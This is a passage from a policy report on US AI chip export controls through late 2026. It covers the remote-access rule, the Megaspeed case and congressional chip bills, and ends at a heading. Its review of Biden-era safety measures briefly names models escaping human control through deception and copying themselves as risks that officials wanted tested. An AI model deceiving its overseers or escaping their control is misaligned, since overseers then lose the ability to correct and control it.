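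A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the quantity and whoever will use them. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. It will review applications case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

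American companies and their subsidiaries do not need these licences, but their suppliers must report each transaction to BIS monthly, giving the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Microsoft can therefore build in Malaysia without permission, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The Tech Portal reported that an earlier article on the plan in *The Information* had also listed Norway and South Africa. *The Information* had expected BIS to exempt American-run data centres that blocked Chinese users. In the final rule, American companies are exempt only from the five-country requirement, so the 12 million TPP limit still applies to them.

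### Narrower and stricter than the Diffusion Rule

The new limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception of 26.9 million TPP a year, but the old figure counted a buyer's purchases and the new one counts what Chinese customers can rent. Four examples show the differences better:

| Situation | Diffusion Rule, if BIS had enforced it | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for its own use | No licence, under the low-volume exception | Licence, case by case |
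| A Polish company buys 60,000 H100s for its own use | Licence, and the order exceeds Poland's ordinary allocation | No licence |
| An American company puts 50,000 H100s in Malaysia for its own use | Licence or special status, with a cap on Malaysia's share of its computing power | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A French data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company to run a finished model | Allowed, since the buyer's certificate restricted renting only for training the most advanced models | Licence, case by case |

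The new rule covers far fewer countries. It doesn't limit how much computing power friendly countries can acquire, and it leaves American companies free to expand abroad.

The rule is stricter about Chinese customers, because it covers running models as well as training them and continues to apply after the sale. It is also stricter for buyers in the five countries, who no longer have any small allowance. Biden's officials tried to limit how much computing power each country could build up, while Trump's tried to find out who was using it. Trump's approach requires less licensing but much more knowledge of data centres' customers.

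### Who wrote the rule

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS normally writes the chip rules, but it described this one in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that the departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

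The disagreement had become public three days earlier, on 13 November, when Treasury Secretary Bessent said on CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company Megaspeed on the Entity List. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). His complaint was about the listing, not the remote-access rule, though the New York Times had reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick also resisted tighter limits on selling Nvidia's better chips to China.

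A listing needs only a majority vote, so the departments Bessent named might have been able to outvote Commerce. But his complaint suggests that Commerce could hold up a decision the others supported.

Trump defended Lutnick and ruled out dismissing him. He acknowledged that Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing, but said the reason was to avoid a "blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. The president publicly accepted that relations with Beijing could be a reason to delay a security measure. The government had at least published a notice when it suspended the Affiliates Rule, but it had nothing to publish about Megaspeed because Commerce had not acted.

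Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive had driven the administration to issue the remote-access rule. The controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than its content, because officials were reportedly drafting controls on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, and the House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026. Nvidia had lobbied against a rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States.

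Bessent did not want stricter controls everywhere. He had negotiated the truce that kept the Affiliates Rule suspended. On 20 November he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published figures on those sales. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the export of 879,868 H200-class chips to Chinese-linked companies, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, both of which the Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping. But 75,000 H200s have a combined TPP of about 1.2 billion, so the government had permitted Alibaba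 to buy about a hundred times as much computing power as a foreign data centre may now offer all its Chinese customers without a licence.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia and reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to a government statement (summarised in Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

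Investigators are looking at whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, which would clearly have been illegal without a licence. Megaspeed denies this and says inspections by BIS, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no violations. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never cleared the company. Megaspeed also reportedly rented out computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's earlier advice appeared to allow this, but some of those arrangements could have been illegal under the broader reading that BIS announced in November.

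The case became a political crisis on 12 November, when Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of chip sales to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Newspapers had reported that he had an affair with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspects of spying for China. China denies the spying allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying that his return posed no national security risk.

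On the day of his reinstatement, BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, The Straits Times reported in *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. It did not say which chips or who might receive them. BIS listed Megaspeed's Thai company and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix by name. If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, listing the parent would have covered any subsidiary in which it held at least half. MSFusion, another of the seven, denies any ownership link to Megaspeed.

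### Does the law cover a computing service?

The requirement for the five countries has a firm legal basis, because it is an ordinary licence for shipping goods. The legal basis for the data-centre limit is more doubtful. ECRA gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and none of these moves when a data centre in Malaysia lets a Chinese customer log in.

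BIS responds that it is regulating the chip and its use. ECRA defines a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, and the regulations have long restricted exports for particular uses, such as nuclear programmes or, since 2022, Chinese supercomputers. If BIS can block the export of a chip for a prohibited use, it can plausibly forbid a later switch to that use.

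The argument is strongest for new shipments, when an exporter knows in advance whom a data centre will serve, and weaker for chips already installed. An operator that takes on a Chinese customer might say that it is still the chips' end user and still uses them to run a data centre. It could also quote BIS's old advice.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend ECRA to cloud computing, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law. This adds to the doubt about BIS's authority to issue the rule, since the bill had not yet become law. A supporter could reply that agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have, because a clear statute discourages lawsuits.

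A lawsuit over this rule is more likely than one over the H200 rule, which relaxed a control. Data-centre operators that stand to lose customers have a reason to sue, although ECRA exempts BIS from most ordinary judicial review. Operators that depend on future supplies of American chips may also prefer applying for licences to fighting BIS in court.

### Finding the customers

BIS now needs information that few people have collected. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of data centres' customers in China when the rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had never had to disclose these details, and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients.

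Colocation makes the problem harder. The data centre provides the building, power and cooling, and a tenant brings its own chips. The tenant may rent the computing power to another company, which may be buying it for someone else. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said colocation operators might know little about the ultimate users. The New York Times alleged an arrangement of this kind in Johor, in which YTL was the landlord, Speedmatrix ran the chips and Alibaba used them.

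Malaysia plans to require data centres to declare their controlled chips and electricity use. But ministers expect to bring the data centre bill to parliament only in 2027, subject to government approval, so it may well come after the February deadline.

The main American sanction is to cut off chip supplies, which gives operators that want Nvidia's next generation a strong reason to comply. Operators that already have all the chips they need have less to lose. BIS can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, and under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face measures including import restrictions.

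### Reactions in Malaysia and China

Malaysia has the most at stake in Southeast Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 123.5 billion ringgit, more than a third, of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of construction would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, The Straits Times reported in *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The loss would be small for the whole economy, but most of it would fall on projects that depend on Chinese customers. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes investors and lenders reassessing the risks in Johor.

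Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", and the trade ministry told data centres not to host or serve the listed companies. But Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips and would need to see shipping documents before acting on the accusations, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing rules before he notified all 117 approved data-centre projects.

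China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chen Hong of East China Normal University told the same newspaper that the administration had acted hastily because of domestic pressure and struggles between departments. Chinese officials might conclude from this that some in Washington would be willing to trade the rule away.

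Holland & Knight's account of 1 December lists no amendments to the rule. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*, and Trump and Xi plan to meet in Miami on 14 December. BIS will take comments until 19 January, nine days after the truce is due to expire and four weeks before data centres need their licences. If Trump agreed to give up the rule before then, BIS could suspend it with a single notice, as it did with the Affiliates Rule.

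## Attempts to write the controls into statute

BIS could withdraw its November rule with one notice, as it could almost every chip control since 2018. Congress could prevent this by putting the limits into a statute, and members of both parties say they want to. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict sales of the strongest AI chips to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In March it voted 42 to 0 for a bill on tracking exported chips. But in early December 2026 no statute yet specified which AI chips BIS had to keep from China, although congressional negotiators had just agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act.

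### Why support in both parties has not been enough

A standalone bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). Sponsors therefore try to attach chip provisions to the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Congressional leaders and committee chairmen settle the final text of the annual defense authorization act in private. A single chairman can block a provision that most members support, and the White House and companies lobby hard at this stage. In 2018, negotiators removed the Senate's provision to restore the ZTE ban.

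Export controls fall under the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House but the Banking Committee in the Senate, so a unanimous vote in the House committee does little to advance a bill if the Banking chairman objects. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee in 2026, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

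Party loyalty probably matters too, because a Republican who votes to forbid a sale also takes a decision away from Trump. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, presented his bill as support for the limits Trump already had in place. But he disagreed with Trump's adviser David Sacks about the H200, telling him, "I advise the opposite".

There is also a reasonable argument for letting BIS set the thresholds. If Congress had written the 2022 thresholds into law, Nvidia could have kept selling the H800 to China until Congress amended them, whereas BIS changed them to cover the H800 in a year.

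### The GAIN AI Act and the 2026 defence act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced AI chips to China. The Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October 2025. Nvidia then led lobbying against it, with White House backing, and negotiators dropped it that December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks confronted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about this at a Senate hearing a year later. Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, yet Huang was now telling senators that the best chips should go to American companies.

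Weeks after Congress dropped the idea, BIS adopted part of it in the supply conditions of its January 2026 rule on the H200. American buyers got some of the protection Banks wanted, but BIS can remove it without congressional approval.

### Limits on investment in Chinese technology

The same defence act did put one related measure into statute, restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. Like chip sales, such investment can help Chinese companies, by bringing them money and business connections. In August 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14105, directing the Treasury to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's rule took effect on 2 January 2025, eighteen days before Trump returned to office.

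The rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others. For AI, the result often depends on how much computation the Chinese company uses to train its model. Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy shares in a private Chinese start-up:

- If the start-up is developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the fund may not invest.
- If the figure is between 10^23 and 10^25, the fund may invest but has to notify the Treasury within 30 days of closing the deal.
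- Below 10^23, the rule normally leaves the investment alone, unless the model is for uses such as military targeting or mass surveillance.

Biden had based the order on emergency powers, so Trump could have ended the programme by letting the emergency lapse. He kept the programme and, in a February 2025 memorandum, proposed widening it.

Congress needed several attempts to make the limits on outbound investment permanent. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement for these investments to the defence bill, but the final act left it out, in part because the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee preferred sanctions on named companies. A stronger version was in a December 2024 spending package that collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package as a whole. The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act passed as part of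 the defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies, extends the limits to countries such as Russia and Iran, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

The same negotiators considered the investment limits and the GAIN AI Act, and both measures were aimed at China and defended on the same security grounds. Trump supported the investment limits, while his White House worked against the GAIN AI Act. No single company stood to lose as much from the investment limits as Nvidia feared losing in China. The investment act leaves much of the detail to the Treasury, as ECRA leaves it to BIS. A later president cannot simply let the programme lapse, but could run it leniently.

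### The bills of 2026

| Bill | Main sponsors | Progress before December 2026 | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Mast in the House, Banks in the Senate | House committee, 42–2 | In the agreed defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Tom Cotton in the Senate | House committee, 42–0 on a similar bill | In the agreed defence package |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts, Chuck Schumer, Jim Risch and Andy Kim in the Senate | Republican leaders accepted it for a Senate amendment to the defence bill | In the agreed defence package |
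| Remote Access Security Act | Mike Lawler in the House | Full House, 369–22 | Not law |

The AI Overwatch Act originally set two thresholds. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower one and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern at all. The version in the defence package would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028, seven months before he leaves office. The act would keep him from offering Blackwell chips to Xi during the ban, but it would hardly stop him from doing anything he has announced, since he said in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years.

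The act would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed banning the H200 too, but the committee took up Mast's bill instead.

Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Blocking a licence would take a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Mast modelled this on the review of foreign arms sales, where the veto has been decisive. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate could not override him. The advance notice may be more useful than the power to block. Mast published the figures on approved H200 exports in November 2026, six months after the last approval they covered. Under the bill, his committee would have known about these exports before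 BIS issued the licences.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the owner's inventory. Exporters would have to report chips that went astray or were tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia undercut this objection on 30 November by announcing that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to install software that can report the chips' location. Huang, who had earlier denied that Nvidia chips were being diverted to China, acknowledged to Congress that week that some were.

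**The MATCH Act** concerns chipmaking machines. US officials would first negotiate with the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to align their controls. If the allies had not aligned them after 150 days, the administration would have to apply US controls to their companies' exports. In December 2024 BIS had exempted those countries from its widest equipment rules, and the act would limit its freedom to make such exceptions. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened one clause so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from servicing them.

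The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips where it sees a serious risk to security or foreign policy (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). BIS issued its November rule without waiting for the bill. Unlike the other bills, the bill would expand the executive's powers without requiring their use, so on its own it would make the November rule easier to defend in court but no harder to repeal. The Overwatch Act contains separate provisions, which Republican senator Dave McCormick backed, to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

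### The argument for leaving it to the president

Sacks objected that Mast's bill would take decisions away from the president. He shared a post on X saying that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", and added "Correct". The post blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff for the bill, though Mast and fifteen other Republicans had sponsored it.

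If a control had been written into statute, the president could not have withdrawn it in exchange for Chinese rare earths in 2025 and would have had to offer something else. Congress would probably take months to repeal the law, even in a crisis.

The bills would still leave most of that room for bargaining. Trump traded away the restriction on chip-design software and the Affiliates Rule, and neither is among the main provisions of the three bills. A legal ban can also help a negotiator, since Xi gains little by pressing Trump for a chip that only Congress can release. The objection applies more strongly to the MATCH Act, which would set a deadline for talks with allies and specify what happens if they fail.

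Democrats reply that the president has used his freedom badly. At a news conference during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said legislation should settle the policy and that Huang should be "nowhere near the negotiating table". Schumer called Trump the first president to have negotiated away export controls. A White House spokesman answered that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology flow abroad. Biden's officials had let Nvidia sell the H800 and the H20, but they had not traded those sales for other concessions.

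The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, arguing that "merely creating the impression" of growing government control over American technology would drive buyers away. The Chinese government publicly questioned the H20 in 2025 after a proposal for built-in tracking, which lends this argument some support. Roll Call, citing Axios, noted that Anthropic did not join the industry's lobbying.

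### The defence bill in December 2026

The House passed its version of the 2027 defence act by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and it contained no comparable chip provisions. Senate Republicans agreed to add the chip bills to a large amendment, but the Senate left its bill until after the November elections. Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

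The Nvidia scandal then gave the bills momentum. On the day Nvidia reinstated Huang, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "ironclad export control legislation" in the defence act and appealed to "traditional Republicans" (Parks, 2026, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*). Scott gave his approval ten days later, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said he was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed, and that the bills had changed very little.

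The package still had to pass. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a combined bill to fund the government and possibly carry the defence act. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December. The main dispute was whether to cut off money for the war with Iran. That dispute could delay the chip bills even though hardly anyone was arguing about them, and bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January have to start again in the next.

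Trump would then receive the bill close to his planned meeting with Xi in Miami. He has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips. To stop the other chip provisions, he would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed a defence act in December 2020 over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him.

### What the Democratic majorities may change

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both chambers of the Congress that starts in January 2027. Akin described their majorities as commanding, with a gain of at least seven Senate seats. Warren, who backs all three chip bills, is in line to replace Scott as chair of the Banking Committee, so the chair's consent should be much easier to get.

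Meeks, who is due to chair House Foreign Affairs, has said the most about his plans. After questioning Huang in private on 1 December, he called the session "just the start" of overdue oversight. He wanted to know why officials had not vetted H200 applications carefully and rejected them, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He also pointed to Nvidia's $25 million gift for Trump's White House ballroom, made a month or two before Trump allowed the H200 sales. Huang says the gift and the decision were unrelated.

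Meeks gave a new account of the payments in an interview reported in ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026). He said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he had stopped a proposed deal as "illegal and unconstitutional", and that officials then devised a regulation to collect the 25 per cent. The committee has not released the transcript. If it confirms Meeks's account, Nvidia's own lawyer shared the critics' view of a direct payment. Meeks intends to call Huang back and ask for Nvidia's records, though he said ending the Iran war was his top priority.

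New laws will be harder to pass because Trump keeps his veto and most bills will still need Republican votes in the Senate. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* nevertheless ranks chip export controls among the AI measures most likely to pass, because both parties support them. Christopher Hodge, an economist at the bank Natixis, expected Trump's powers over trade and foreign policy to stay "largely unfettered", according to *Trump is still in charge, but Democrats gain leverage* (2026).

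The new chairmen can issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, and Democrats will have more say over BIS's budget and who is confirmed to run it. These powers mostly affect licensing. Officials who expect to explain each approval at a hearing may approve fewer licences, even when the review policy would allow more.

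## AI safety measures outside export control after January 2025

Most of Biden's chip controls were still in force at the end of 2026. He also left several safety-related measures that did not rely on export law, most of which began with his October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and his officials then dropped some of its parts and rewrote others.

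| Measure | Legal form | Main reason officials gave | January 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Safety, security, civil rights, jobs and other aims | In force | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Reports on large training runs | BIS rule under the Defense Production Act | National defence | Proposed | Never final |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Commerce rule under emergency powers | National security | Proposed | Never final |
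| AI Safety Institute | Office inside the Commerce Department | Testing AI for safety | Operating | Renamed, still testing models |
| National security memorandum on AI | Presidential memorandum | National security | In force | Replaced in June 2026 |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | Memorandum from the White House budget office | Public safety and rights | In force | Replaced in April 2025 |
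| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Condition on federal research money | Preventing biological weapons | Issued | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |

The limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies held up better than any of the other measures, since Trump kept them and Congress wrote them into law.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and set out eight principles, only one of which was mainly about safety and security. The others covered competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and American leadership abroad. The civil rights principle built on a Biden order on racial equity, which Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order.

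For very capable AI, the most important part was the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that was good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

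The order relied on the emergency powers that Biden reported to Congress in the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government prepare industry to support national defence. Biden directed the Commerce Secretary to use the act to collect information from AI developers.

Trump gave no reason specific to AI for revoking Biden's AI order. His revocation order opened with complaints about diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation. It listed Biden's AI order between one on COVID vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Three days later Trump signed his own AI order, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".

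Revoking the order did not cancel what agencies had already done under it. Trump told the heads of his domestic policy and economic councils to review those actions, and officials could rescind, replace or amend each one separately.

### Reports on large training runs

In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring American companies to report regularly if they planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2024). The AI Diffusion Rule later used the same threshold.

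A company would also have to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, if its machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits a second. About 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips working on 16-bit numbers would reach that peak. At peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

Suppose a company decided in March to start a training run above the threshold in September. The process would go as follows:

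1. The company would notify BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered plans for the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. They would cover the training itself, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and what its tests for dangerous capabilities had found.
3. The company would notify BIS again every quarter. If it had no more such plans, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

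BIS estimated that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that answering would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. That is little paperwork for companies of this size. They had more reason to worry about whether the information they submitted, which BIS itself called "extremely sensitive", would stay secret.

BIS justified the proposal almost entirely on national defence grounds. It expected arms makers to build these models into aircraft, satellites and cyber defences, so it said officials needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. BIS also wanted test results on biological weapons, hacking and models' ability to copy themselves, to prepare for misuse by foreign adversaries.

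The security case for the reporting rule was as detailed as the one for the chip controls, but BIS never issued a final rule, partly because of timing. ECRA exempts export controls from ordinary rulemaking, but BIS could not use that exemption because the proposal relied on the Defense Production Act. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, fourteen weeks before Biden left office. BIS had already collected the information through a mandatory survey in January 2024, but companies had no continuing duty to report.

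When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended the instruction to collect reports but not BIS's authority to collect them. BIS held that authority under the Defense Production Act through a 2012 executive order, which he did not revoke. A later president could start again from the same draft as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

### Customer checks for cloud providers

The proposal for cloud companies began with an order Trump issued on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American computers. Biden's order added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes the 2024 proposal as carrying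 out both presidents' orders.

Commerce published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), Alan Estevez, then head of the agency, said its aim was to stop malicious foreign actors from using American cloud infrastructure against the United States.

An American cloud provider would have to collect a foreign company's name, address, payment details and contact information, record the internet addresses it used, and identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of it. The provider would check these details, refuse or restrict the account if it could not establish who the customer was, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. If the customer trained a large model that could help with cyber attacks, the provider would have to tell the Commerce Department. The department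 could also restrict particular foreign customers' access to American cloud services.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) as proposed and not enacted. Commerce under Biden proposed the rule three years after Trump's 2021 order and did not finish it in the year it had left. Trump's appointees did not finish it either, although Trump kept the order. In March 2025 he extended the emergency over foreign cyber attacks for another year, and his notice in the Federal Register (2025) listed the order among the steps taken to address it. Commerce could therefore have gone ahead with the identity checks without Biden's addition on AI.

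The November 2026 export control rule on remote access brought back some of the same checks. The 2024 proposal was broader because it would have covered data centres in the United States and foreign customers from any country.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute had no power to block a model and tested models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. Because no statute created the institute, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could have closed it.

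Instead, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that for too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." But he described the centre's own work largely in terms of national security. It would test AI systems for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in models from rival countries.

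The new list of tasks left out the third danger in Biden's definition, a model that escapes human control. It included a task for the centre to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which is outside a safety institute's usual remit.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name with support from both parties. The centre's later work supports this view. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave its staff versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which shows testers what a model can do if someone gets past its protections.

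OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so every major American developer of frontier models was taking part. The centre's position was still weak. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his links to Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to loosen limits on autonomous weapons. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give the centre a basis in law, but none had passed.

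### Rules for the government's own use of AI

Biden signed his national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. LawAI was referring to this memorandum when it predicted continuity between administrations. Trump left the memorandum in place for fifteen months after his national security adviser's review of such memoranda was due.

On 5 June 2026, less than seventeen months into his term, Trump rescinded Biden's national security memorandum on AI, along with its associated guidance, and issued his own memorandum. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes a policy built on faster AI adoption, adaptation of commercial systems, reliability and accountability. Some safety language survived under the heading of assurance, which requires agencies to make sure that their AI is "steerable and controllable". Trump also banned the use of AI for censorship or unlawful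 surveillance. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* notes that he revoked certain restrictions Biden had placed on the agencies.

The rules for civilian agencies changed earlier but perhaps less. In a March 2024 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test and monitor AI systems that could affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using any that did not meet its standards by December. In April 2025, under Trump, the office replaced this memorandum with one that combined the two categories into "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. Agencies still had to test such systems before use, assess their effects and provide human oversight.

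Biden's officials had defended these rules as protecting the public's safety and rights, and had exempted national security systems from them. Much of their substance survived anyway. Trump had signed an order on trustworthy AI in the federal government in December 2020, so his officials could return to a policy partly his own.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. Biden's AI order led the White House science office to issue a framework in April 2024 for screening both the sequences ordered and the customers. Scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that did this screening, which gave suppliers a commercial reason to screen even though the framework did not bind them directly.

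In May 2025, Trump's order on the safety and security of biological research gave the office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for a stronger version that would be enforced, rather than relying on suppliers' assurances that they were screening. Officials in both administrations had the same fear and wanted the same kind of check. A supplier deciding in mid-2025 whether to invest in screening still could not know what standard it would have to meet.

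### The return of model testing in June 2026

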